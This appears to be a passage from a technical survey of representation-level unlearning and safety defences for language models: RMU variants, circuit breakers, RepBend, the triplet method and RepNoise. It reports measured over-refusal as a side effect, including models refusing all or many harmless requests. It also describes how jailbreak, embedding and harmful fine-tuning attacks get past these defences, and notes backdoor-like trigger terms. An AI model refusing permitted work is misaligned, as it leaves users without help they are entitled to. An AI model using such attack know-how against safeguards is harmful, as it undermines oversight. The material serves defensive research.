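This also explains why CUT could work even though it picked a different keyword's vector for each batch. The vectors all pointed from an expert prompt to a novice prompt, so they probably had much in common, and their average would not be close to zero.

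The cosine similarity of 0.11 for the fixed vector implies that the added component was about nine times as long as the original activation, assuming that activation was still present and the component was at right angles to it. This is the case described in the earlier example, where the original content kept 11% of its strength.

### Moving some coordinates more than others: SRMU

RMU treats all coordinates of an activation alike, although some probably matter more for the hazardous subject than others. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a selective version, SRMU, that weights each coordinate by how active it is on hazardous text compared with benign text. If $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the average activations on the two kinds of text, the best of their three formulas is

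$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They divide $I$ by its largest value to get weights of at most 1, then set the target to

$$t = c\,(V \odot I)$$

Here $V$ contains a random sign, +1 or −1, for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For example, suppose two coordinates average 4 and 1 on hazardous text and both average 1 on benign text. The logarithms are 1.61 and 0.69, which give weights of 1 and 0.43. With signs of +1 and −1 and $c = 10$, the target is (10, −4.3). A coordinate with a weight near zero has a target near zero, so SRMU does not preserve its original value.

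Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B with benign text from Wikitext, and again with benign text from the same fields as the hazardous text. In the second setting, the benign and hazardous texts had 20.8% of individual words in common in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity.

| Method | WMDP, Wikitext | MMLU, Wikitext | WMDP, same field | MMLU, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
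| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext, SRMU is hardly distinguishable from RMU. The standard errors are about 0.8 points for the WMDP averages and about 0.4 for the MMLU scores. When the benign text comes from the same field as the harmful text, all three methods remove much less of the harmful knowledge, as the formula for $m$ predicts, and more of the general knowledge. The preservation term then covers only biology or computing instead of the wide range of subjects in Wikipedia.

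SRMU clearly leads in this harder setting, but mainly because of biology, where it scored 38.3% and RMU scored 48.5%. In cybersecurity, SRMU and Adaptive RMU scored about the same, at 37.1% and 37.7%. All these scores are still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The ablation, which used Wikitext, doesn't establish which part of SRMU helps.

| Version of SRMU | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.2 | 57.1 |
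| No weights on coordinates | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| All signs +1 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| All signs −1 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 instead of signs | 27.6 | 56.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both the random signs and the weights are necessary. But random numbers from 0 to 1 did almost as well as random signs, so the signs themselves seem to add little. Removing the weights also makes the target vector longer, since no weight exceeds 1, and the extra length alone could explain why both WMDP and MMLU scores fell.

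The collapse with equal signs is harder to explain. A vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 typically points only about 30 degrees away from the vector with +1 everywhere, yet using it as the target preserved MMLU scores. It is also only 58% as long, so length may again play a part. But length cannot be the whole reason, because a target with random signs is just as long as one with equal signs and did not cause the collapse. Repeating the ablation with targets of equal length would separate the effects of length and direction.

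### Benign questions that contain hazardous terms

A model's average MMLU score can hide large drops in a few subjects. If a model lost 30 points in each of two subjects, its average over all 57 would fall by only about one point. Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved scores for college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered those for virology and computer security.

*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single term from the hazardous texts can make models misbehave when it appears in an otherwise benign question, even if nobody is trying to attack the model. It compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour whenever it appears in the input. Here the unlearning creates the trigger, because it trains the model to produce disrupted activations when the input contains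 language from the hazardous texts.

The preservation term does little to protect a question if the benign text contains nothing similar. Suppose that Wikitext activations move 1% as far as the harmful ones, but activations for a question about a virus vaccine move 30% as far. If the target is 100 away, the harmful activation moves about 89 and the vaccine question's activation about 27, which is a severe disruption if its original length was 10. If the target is only 20 away, the vaccine question's activation moves about 5. Stronger unlearning can therefore make ordinary questions more fragile even when the average MMLU score barely changes.

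Adding benign virology texts to training would protect such questions, but Chen and colleagues found that benign text from the same field made models forget less with all the methods. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* proposes random noise augmentation, which adds noise during unlearning and works with different models and misdirection methods. The noise should make a model more robust to small shifts in its activations, but it will probably help less when a hazardous term moves an activation by more than the activation's own length.

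### Vectors that change the model's behaviour

*Beyond Forgetting* also replaced the random vector in RAd with vectors for concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. It found each vector by training a linear classifier to distinguish activations with the concept from those without it. On Zephyr-7B, nearly all these vectors lowered WMDP accuracy to between 24.6% and 28.2%, about as far as random vectors did. This supports the view that the direction matters little for forgetting, although it greatly affected the model's other behavior.

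| Model and vector | Side effect | Before | After | After, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Score on truthfulness questions | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 44.9% | 16.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, naming capitals | Capitals given without instructions | 24.6% | 69.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 100% | 4.8% |

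The refusal result suggests that multiple-choice benchmarks are not enough to evaluate unlearning. Llama scored 62.5% on MMLU with the refusal vector and 62.7% with a random one. On WMDP, it scored 31.8% with the refusal vector and 34.0% with the random one. The refusal vector looks slightly better on these two benchmarks, although the resulting model refuses everything. Multiple-choice scoring typically compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so it may miss that the model would refuse to write an answer.

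The harmless instructions were not part of the hazardous text, so the misdirection evidently spread well beyond its intended inputs. Misdirection towards a random vector may spread just as far without producing a recognisable behaviour. In one test with a random vector, Mistral-7B labelled only 6.1% of positive reviews correctly, down from 89.8%, and answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of them. In the matching test on negative reviews, a random vector did almost no harm, so the damage seems to vary between training runs.

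Removing a concept's direction instead of adding it can make a model less safe, and a developer who measured only hazardous knowledge would miss this. When *Beyond Forgetting* removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations on hazardous text, the model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 58.7% to 38.4%, but the share of harmful instructions it refused also fell, from 98.1% to 1.9%.

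Random vectors also work less well in some models than in others. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%. A vector for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 42.6%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 9.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the random vector.

### Pushing hazardous text away from benign text

RMU is still the standard comparison for new unlearning methods. Wang and colleagues report that their method, which restricts updates to directions that benign text hardly uses, gave lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) proposes CLReg, a loss that separates the representations of hazardous or private text from those of benign text and, unlike RMU, has no target vector. Another unlearning loss can then remove the hazardous or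 private representations with less damage to the benign ones.

For each text to forget, Tang and Khanna average the activations over its tokens to get one vector $z_i$, and do the same for a paraphrase, $z_i^+$. Each benign text gives a vector $z_j^-$. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss for one pair is

$$-2\tau\,\log\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(z_i, z_i^+) - s(z_i, z_j^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

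This pulls a text towards its own paraphrase and pushes it away from benign text. The loss becomes small once the text's similarity to the paraphrase exceeds its similarity to the benign text by much more than $\tau$. For example, with $\tau = 0.1$, similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.7 to the benign text give a loss of 0.025. If the similarity to the benign text falls to 0.3, the loss is 0.0005.

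CLReg does the opposite of distribution matching. TEA, the text-encoder method described earlier, tries to make explicit and harmless prompts indistinguishable, whereas CLReg separates the texts to forget from the benign texts. In one test on Llama 3 8B, it raised the MMD between them from 0.015 to 0.073. TEA relies on the new embeddings alone to make the images harmless, but CLReg works alongside a loss that changes the model's answers, and separating the texts makes it easier for that loss to affect only some of those answers.

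Tang and Khanna combined CLReg with several existing losses and tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses books and news articles. It worked best with SimNPO, which lowers the probability of answers the model should forget. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines forgetting with preserved ability.

| Test | RMU | SimNPO | SimNPO with CLReg |
|---|---|---|---|
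| TOFU, Llama 3 8B | 0.704 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, Llama 3 3B | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
| MUSE, books | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| MUSE, news | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.572 |

The TOFU scores understate how much RMU suppresses. On the 8B model, RMU reduced the average probability of the correct answers to 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for SimNPO with CLReg. RMU lost points because TOFU also checks whether the model behaves like one that never saw the texts, and disrupting the activations makes it behave differently. That check matters for privacy, since unusual behaviour can reveal that someone asked for data to be removed, but it matters much less for knowledge about weapons. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.677 for RMU and 0.674 for SimNPO with CLReg. The case for CLReg is stronger on preserving ability, where the 8B model scored 0.698 on TOFU, against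 0.656 with RMU.

Tang and Khanna tested whether separation itself helps or whether CLReg merely adds more training. They first trained the 3B model with CLReg and a preservation term but no loss for forgetting, then ran SimNPO without CLReg. The final score was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total number of passes through the data. The same procedure raised the score of NPO, a related method, from 0.654 to 0.704. This is better evidence than the main comparison because the second stage differed only in its starting model.

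CLReg worked best on the last layer, and applying it to more layers usually lowered the score. It needs few benign examples for comparison, since the score was 0.803 with one per text and 0.807 with 32, but it increases training time by 34% to 49%. Further training can often recover suppressed knowledge, and Tang and Khanna found that CLReg slows this recovery but does not prevent it.

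## Pushing harmful activations away from their original positions: circuit breakers and their successors

RMU requires choosing the direction and length of the vector that replaces a harmful activation. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting, which avoids both choices. It turns each harmful activation away from the original model's activation until the two are at right angles. Zou and colleagues call the result a circuit breaker because a model that begins a harmful reply soon breaks off into meaningless text.

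Two successors to circuit breakers, both from 2025, change where the push stops. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepBend, which sets no limit on the push. The triplet method of Simko and colleagues stops pushing at a margin and also gathers the harmful activations together. In their developers' own tests, both methods did better than circuit breakers against some attacks. Later tests found problems that the first evaluations had missed, including many refusals of harmless requests by one released model and a severe loss of mathematical ability in another.

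### The loss and its changing weights

Let $h$ be the original model's activation on a harmful text and $h'$ the activation of the model in training, with $b$ and $b'$ for a benign text. The push term and the preservation term are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \max\bigl(0,\, \cos(h', h)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \|b' - b\|$$

Their weights change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the full loss is

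$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$, so the weight on the push falls from 10 to 5 during training while the weight on preservation rises from 0 to 5. Training can therefore move the harmful activations almost freely at first. Once they are at a right angle to their original positions, the push contributes nothing, so the later steps probably mostly repair the benign activations.

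Training pushes harmful activations away from their original positions at layers 10 and 20. It keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, in every layer up to the 20th. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### One harmful example through the update

A typical training example is a harmful request with a detailed reply, both written by a model without safety training. Llama 3 would normally refuse such a request, so its activations might reflect the refusal instead of the harmful content. Zou and colleagues therefore remove the request from some examples.

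Suppose that one token of the reply has the original activation (10, 0). The push has no effect at exactly this position, as with the origin push in the student project, so suppose that small numerical errors have started the movement and training has since brought the activation to (8, 6). The gradient of the push is

$$\frac{1}{\|h'\|}\left(\frac{h}{\|h\|} - \cos(h',h)\,\frac{h'}{\|h'\|}\right) = (0.036,\, -0.048)$$

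Training moves the activation in the opposite direction. With an unrealistically large step size of 50, it passes the right angle in three steps.

| Step | Activation | Cosine similarity to the original | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8.0, 6.0) | 0.80 | 10.0 |
| 1 | (6.2, 8.4) | 0.59 | 10.4 |
| 2 | (3.1, 10.7) | 0.28 | 11.1 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 11.9) | −0.09 | 11.9 |

After the third step the cosine is negative, so the push is zero and the activation stays where it is unless another term moves it. The activation also grows longer, because each step is at right angles to its current direction. This may partly explain why Zou and colleagues often saw activations lengthen dramatically, even though their loss ignores length. In RMU, by contrast, a large length has to be set by hand.

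They checked the effect on real activations by giving Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful reply. From layer 10 onwards, the cosines dropped and the lengths changed sharply before the model had written anything itself. At layer 5, before the first target layer, both barely changed. In one test on Mistral 7B, the disruption began only after the model had started to write.

### The 2024 results and ablations

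Zou and colleagues tested direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. They measured capability with MT-Bench, in which a second model grades conversations out of 10, and counted how many of 500 harmless requests from real users the model refused.

| Model | Average ASR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
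| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The attack success rate fell by about 90% in both models, with almost no loss on MT-Bench. Llama 3 refused 31 requests, up from 11, though Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

The training data ablations used Llama 3 and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over six kinds of test. Removing the harmful texts designed to get past the model's refusals raised the ASR from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving refusals out of the benign data lowered it to 0.6% but also reduced capability. Training only on cybercrime examples protected less well against other kinds of harm than training on the broader category of illegal activities.

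For the loss, they compared the right-angle push with three kinds of random target.

| Loss | ASR, Llama 3 | MT-Bench, Llama 3 | ASR, Mistral | MT-Bench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a right angle | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |
| One fixed random target (RMU) | did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New random target at each step | did not converge | – | not reported | – |
| New random target with positive coordinates | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | below 7.5 |

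The right-angle push is clearly best on Llama 3. On Mistral, the random targets gave a lower attack success rate but also lower capability, so the choice there depends on how much capability a developer will give up.

Both results for changing targets depend on the average of the targets, as in the test with changing vectors in *Beyond Forgetting*. Targets spread evenly around zero average to zero, but targets with only positive coordinates share a common direction, which gives the model an almost fixed target.

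RMU may have failed on Llama 3 because of its tuning, since Zou and colleagues note that its target length needs a lot of adjustment. Yousefpour and colleagues later trained RMU on Llama 3 8B and reduced the average ASR over their eight tests from 34.0% to 10.8%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.84 to 4.01. This supports the preference for pushing activations away without a random target, at least on this model.

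Changing the activations may not be necessary. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect harmful activations in the unmodified Llama 3 and stop the reply. At about the same rate of false alarms as circuit breakers, the classifier reduced the ASR over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier, and one who did might evade it.

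### RepBend: vector differences without a limit

RepBend takes its idea from activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding the difference between two activations while the model runs. Yousefpour and colleagues put such differences into a training loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|b'-b\| - \alpha\|h'-h\| - \beta\, C + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')$$

The first term preserves benign activations, and the second pushes harmful ones away from their original positions. $C$ is the average cosine similarity among the new activations on harmful prompts. The last term compares the output probabilities $p$ of the original model with the new probabilities $p'$ on benign text.

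The benign data include refusals of harmful prompts, and $C$ covers both these refusals and harmful replies. The first term holds the activations for refusals in place, while $C$ turns those for harmful replies towards the same direction. In effect, RepBend pushes harmful activations away from their original positions and pulls them towards refusal.

The push has no limit, and the preservation term cannot supply one. Suppose that benign activations move by a fraction $\rho$ of the distance $m$ that harmful ones move. With the default $\alpha = 0.5$, the first two terms add up to

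$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho m - \tfrac{1}{2}m = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)\,m$$

This falls without limit as $m$ grows, for any $\rho$ below 1. If $\rho$ is 10%, each additional 100 units of movement in the harmful activation lowers the loss by another 45. RMU's loss has a minimum in the same situation because its squared errors eventually outweigh the benefit. RepBend instead relies on the output term and on stopping training in time. Yousefpour and colleagues chose 300 steps for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B after trying four values.

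Their ablations repeated each comparison with six combinations of the other settings. Without $C$, safety became much worse, but all tested values above zero worked about equally well. Without the output term, the model refused more harmless requests, while a large weight on that term let more attacks through. Pushing activations in later layers gave the lowest ASR, though it took more tuning to keep general ability high.

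They also retrained circuit breakers themselves and compared both methods with the original models. Capability is an average over eight benchmarks.

| Model and method | ASR, attacks through prompts | ASR, attacks with access to the model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 46.5% | 84.2% | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 13.9% | 28.1% | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B, RepBend | 3.5% | 2.8% | 57.7 |
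| Llama 3 8B, original | 14.1% | 67.2% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.9% | 18.0% | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 65.9 |

RepBend was much safer than circuit breakers on Mistral. On Llama 3, the two methods were equally safe against prompt attacks, and nearly nine-tenths of RepBend's overall advantage came from one attack on the model's input embeddings. That attack succeeded 41.7% of the time against circuit breakers and 3.3% of the time against RepBend.

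RepBend's large lead against this attack depends on the attack's settings and on the judge. Simko and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the released Llama 3 models with six settings instead of one. Under one setting, RepBend had an ASR of 20% and circuit breakers 2%, while under another RepBend had 2% and circuit breakers 12%. When they counted the most harmful of the six replies to each request, RepBend did worse, with 39.0% against 29.3% for circuit breakers. These figures come from StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how useful a harmful reply is. The HarmBench judge, which often counts as successful attacks replies that start harmfully and then turn into nonsense, gave the opposite order, with 73.2% for RepBend and 90.2% for circuit breakers.

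### The triplet method: separating two groups

Simko and colleagues point out that the circuit breaker loss fits the form of an early contrastive loss from 2006. The preservation term keeps each benign activation near its original position, and the other term pushes each harmful activation to a cosine distance ($1-\cos$) of at least 1 from its original position, which means an angle of at least 90 degrees.

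In this view circuit breakers leave out two things. Nothing separates new harmful activations from new benign ones, and nothing draws the harmful ones together. The triplet method adds both by comparing distances. Let $\bar h'$ be the average new harmful activation in a batch and $d$ a distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(h', \bar h') - d(h', h) + m_h\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(b', b) - d(b', \bar h') + m_b\bigr)$$

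The first loss is zero once a harmful activation is closer to the harmful average than to its old position by at least the margin $m_h$. Suppose the old activation is (10, 0), the new one is (6.2, 8.4) and the harmful average is (0, 12). The new activation is 9.2 from the old position and 7.2 from the average, so with a margin of 5, the loss is 7.2 − 9.2 + 5 = 3.0. If the new activation moves to (1, 12), those distances become 15 and 1, and the loss is zero. A third term matches the model's output probabilities on benign text, as in RepBend.

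The last addition supplies harder training examples, again because Llama 3 refuses most plain harmful requests. During training, Simko and colleagues add a small module that alters the activations so that the model complies, and they retrain this module as the defence improves. About 30% of the harmful activations come from it. Training takes up to 12 hours, compared with 20 minutes for Zou and colleagues, who used an older graphics processor.

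The ablation adds the parts one at a time on Llama 3 8B. ASR is the share of replies that StrongREJECT counts as harmful, and GSM8K tests math with school word problems.

| Method | ASR, GCG | ASR, embedding attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 90.2% | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4% | 29.3% | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 0.0% | 39.0% | 49.1 |
| Push with a margin | 2.9% | 22.0% | 74.8 |
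| and a pull to the harmful average | 1.4% | 7.3% | 73.8 |
| and separation of benign activations | 0.0% | 12.2% | 74.3 |
| and harder examples | 0.0% | 4.9% | 74.9 |

The embedding test used only 41 requests, so these rates mean 12 successful attacks against circuit breakers and 9, 3, 5 and 2 against the four versions of the triplet method. The pull towards the harmful average made the largest difference, which agrees with RepBend's ablation, where removing the similarity term worsened results the most. Gathering the harmful activations in one place probably helps because it leaves the model less information for answering any particular request in detail.

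The evidence for separating benign activations is weaker. With it, successful GCG attacks fell from apparently one to zero, but successful embedding attacks rose from three to five. Simko and colleagues nevertheless consider the separation important, partly because of a test with altered inputs. They translated 159 harmful requests and replies into five languages or randomly changed their capitalization, then compared how far training had moved the activations of the altered and plain versions. A ratio of 1 means both moved the same distance. The least-moved version of each request had an average ratio of 0.63 under circuit breakers, 0.70 under RepBend, 0.78 under the triplet method without the separation and 0.80 with it. The last difference is small, and the ratio measures movement rather than safety.

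On Mistral 7B, the triplet method's advantage over circuit breakers mostly disappeared. StrongREJECT rated 34.1% of the embedding attacks as successful against the triplet method and 41.5% against circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. The HarmBench judge again reversed the order, with 97.6% for the triplet method and 85.4% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for Llama 3 and suggest that Mistral may need its own.

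### A right angle, a margin or no limit

The three stopping rules behave differently even in two dimensions. Suppose again that the original activation is (10, 0). The table gives the loss for a push to a right angle, a push on distance with a margin of 20, and a push on distance with no limit.

| New activation | Right angle | Margin | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 0.80 | 13.7 | −6.3 |
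| (0, 10) | 0 | 5.9 | −14.1 |
| (0, 30) | 0 | 0 | −31.6 |
| (0, 100) | 0 | 0 | −100.5 |
| (30, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | −20.0 |

As the last row shows, an activation can satisfy a distance margin by tripling in length without changing direction. The next layer rescales its input, so the harmful content could remain nearly intact. Pushing on cosine similarity avoids this problem, but it ignores length even when length matters.

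Simko and colleagues try to cover both cases by mixing the two kinds of distance. But they set the margin $m_h$ to 1,500, while a cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the cosine part can hardly affect when the push stops. With such a large margin, the push may continue until training ends after 1,100 steps, in which case the number of steps would limit it, as in RepBend.

The closest comparison between a right angle and a margin is between circuit breakers and the simplest version of the triplet method. Their results were similar, with 12 and 9 successful embedding attacks and nearly equal GSM8K scores. The closest comparison between no limit and a margin is between RepBend and the triplet version that adds a pull to the harmful average. RepBend allowed 16 successful attacks and scored 49.1 points on GSM8K, while the triplet version allowed 3 and scored 73.8. The methods in each pair also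 differ in other ways, such as the layers, the distances and the training data, but the second gap is so large that an unlimited push looks like a poor choice without careful checks on when to stop.

The GSM8K loss also calls for caution, because Yousefpour and colleagues measured a drop only from 74.5 to 73.0 for RepBend on Llama 3 8B. The two groups may have formatted the questions differently, and text unlike the training conversations could trigger the same breakdown as a harmful reply. In an example from Simko and colleagues, a model trained with RepBend starts a sum about insects in a garden correctly and then repeats meaningless syllables. They found no loss for RepBend on Mistral 7B, where the score rose from 41.8 to 42.2. An unlimited push can evidently work, but it is easier to get wrong.

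### Preserving activations or output probabilities

Circuit breakers preserve only activations. RepBend and the triplet method also preserve the output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the new model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.03. If it gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so that it prefers a different token, the divergence is 0.63.

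Preserving a model's activations is different from preserving its output. If training doubled the length of a last-layer activation without changing its direction, the model would rescale the activation before computing the probabilities and give the same output. The distance between the old and new activations would be large, but the KL divergence between the outputs would be zero. Conversely, a small change in an activation can change which token is most likely if two tokens were almost equally likely. Matching the output therefore lets the activations change more while preserving what the user sees. However, it protects only the predictions on the training texts, and a changed activation might still cause problems on other inputs.

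Circuit breakers need an output term less because their adapters end at layer 20 and the later layers are unchanged. If all the benign activations at layer 20 stayed in place, the output on benign inputs would stay the same too. The other two methods push activations in later layers, up to the last one, so they leave fewer unchanged layers, or none, between the push and the output.

The triplet method also preserves activations only loosely. Its benign loss is zero whenever the activation is closer to its old position than to the harmful average by at least $m_b$, which Simko and colleagues set to 500. A benign activation 2,000 from the harmful average could therefore be 1,500 from its old position without any penalty. Their two simpler versions don't allow this, because they don't compare benign activations with the harmful average. Yet all the versions scored between 73.8 and 74.9 on GSM8K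 and between 63.4 and 63.9 on MMLU, compared with 75.4 and 63.7 for the original model. Preserving activations strictly had no visible benefit when the output term was also present.

Only RepBend's ablation removes the output term directly. Without the term, the model refused more harmless prompts, but the paper does not report the effect on mathematics or general knowledge. Circuit breakers kept the original GSM8K score without an output term, whereas the released RepBend model lost 26 points despite having one. In these experiments, the strength of the push seems to have affected capability more than the kind of preservation did.

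As with the refusal vector in *Beyond Forgetting*, multiple-choice tests missed most of the damage. RepBend's MMLU score fell only from 63.7 to 60.3, and it improved on two other multiple-choice tests. But its score for written answers on TruthfulQA fell from 46.4 to 2.1.

### Over-refusal and robustness in later tests

Yousefpour and colleagues counted how often Llama 3 8B answered harmless prompts that look harmful. They tested both the circuit-breaker model its developers released and their own retrained version.

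| Llama 3 8B | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Circuit breakers, released | 85.8% | 52.4% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| RepBend | 84.1% | 89.2% |

The released model showed no decline on the first test but refused almost half of the harmless prompts in the second. The training data probably explain much of this difference. Zou and colleagues included XSTest among the benign texts that their model should preserve, so good results on it are weak evidence about other prompts. The second test is biased in the other direction, because Yousefpour and colleagues took part of their training data from WildJailbreak. What a model refuses apparently depends at least as much on the benign examples as on the loss function.

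*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports more favorable results for circuit breakers. Llama 3 8B refused 16.5% of harmless prompts with circuit breakers and between 20.0% and 39.5% with the other defences tested. Circuit breakers also had the lowest refusal rates on Llama 2 7B (17.0%) and Gemma 7B (16.5%). On Mistral 7B, their rate was 27.0%, compared with 8.5% for the paper's own method. The comparison doesn't include the original models, so it doesn't show how much circuit breakers increased refusals of harmless prompts.

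The released checkpoint is also unreliable evidence of how circuit breaking affects capability. *AnchorRep* (2026) measured an MT-Bench score of 7.20 for the released Llama 3 model, compared with 6.44 for the original model. A version retrained with the official recipe lost 0.18 points. Safety training rarely improves general conversation, so something other than the published recipe may have helped the released model. The retrained model's loss is consistent with the small loss that Zou and colleagues reported.

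Circuit breakers may also transfer poorly to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) adapted them to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that they protected it poorly, while two methods that do not target activations blocked some attacks well. The group was presenting a competing defence, and Jeung also worked on RepBend, so an independent test would carry more weight. But a reasoning model has many more steps at which harmful content can appear, and training on ordinary replies plausibly covers too few of them.

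RepBend's robustness depends on the kind of access an attacker has. Against an attack that edits the weights of Llama 3 8B, Yousefpour and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.9%, compared with 33.8% for the released circuit-breaker model and 80.3% for the original. Against SCAV, an attack on embeddings, RepBend reduced the ASR only from 58.4% to 39.1%. They also found that a model trained with RepBend relearns harmful content when fine-tuned on unsafe data, so anyone who can download and retrain the model can undo the defence.

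## Matching harmful activations to random noise: RepNoise

Anyone with a model's weights can often undo its safety training by briefly training it on harmful examples. Representation noising (RepNoise) is meant to prevent this. It changes the model's activations on harmful answers so that they statistically resemble random noise at every layer, which should leave little harmful information for further training to recover.

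Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise in 2024. In their tests, it withstood retraining that overcame every alternative they tried, and it hardly changed the model's benchmark scores. Another group has since reproduced their figures, but the protection has not proved durable. It is also unclear how much of the original protection came from the noise.

### Harmful fine-tuning as a threat

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular task. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples are harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The threat is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it also applies to stolen weights and to commercial services that let customers fine-tune a model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer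 cannot monitor or moderate a model once its weights are public, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

Refusal training gives little protection because it changes too little of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often leaves a model's capabilities intact and adds only a thin "wrapper" around them, which further training can remove.

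Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a successful defence:

- Resistance: an attacker needs as many training steps as possible before the model's harmfulness passes a chosen threshold.
- Stability: the model still does its ordinary work.
- Generalisation: the defence works against harmful examples that the defender has not seen.
- Trainability: other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks.

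The last condition rules out simply making the model impossible to train. The defender also has to finish before release and cannot intervene afterwards.

### The three loss terms

RepNoise trains on 10,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has one harmful question, a harmful answer to it, and a safe answer such as a refusal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - b\,\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

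The preservation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the safe answers. Unlike the preservation terms in RMU and circuit breakers, it does not compare activations with those of the original model.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the same loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, which is called gradient ascent. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so lowering a harmful token's probability from 50% to 1% raises the loss from 0.7 to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit and could overwhelm the other terms, so Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm. Raising the loss from 20 to 40 then changes this term by the same amount as raising it from 2 to 4.

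Gradient ascent alone can leave the harmful information in place. The last layer could learn to give harmful tokens a low probability while the earlier layers still compute the harmful answer, and an attacker would then only have to retrain the last layer. The noise term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ acts directly on the activations. It is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the activations on harmful answers and a fresh sample of Gaussian noise whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

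For the same reason, both loss terms for harmful data apply at every layer. To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ at a middle layer, RepNoise feeds that layer's activation directly into the model's final step and measures how well it predicts the harmful answer. The noise term uses only what each layer adds to the previous layer's output, because the full activations are too similar from layer to layer.

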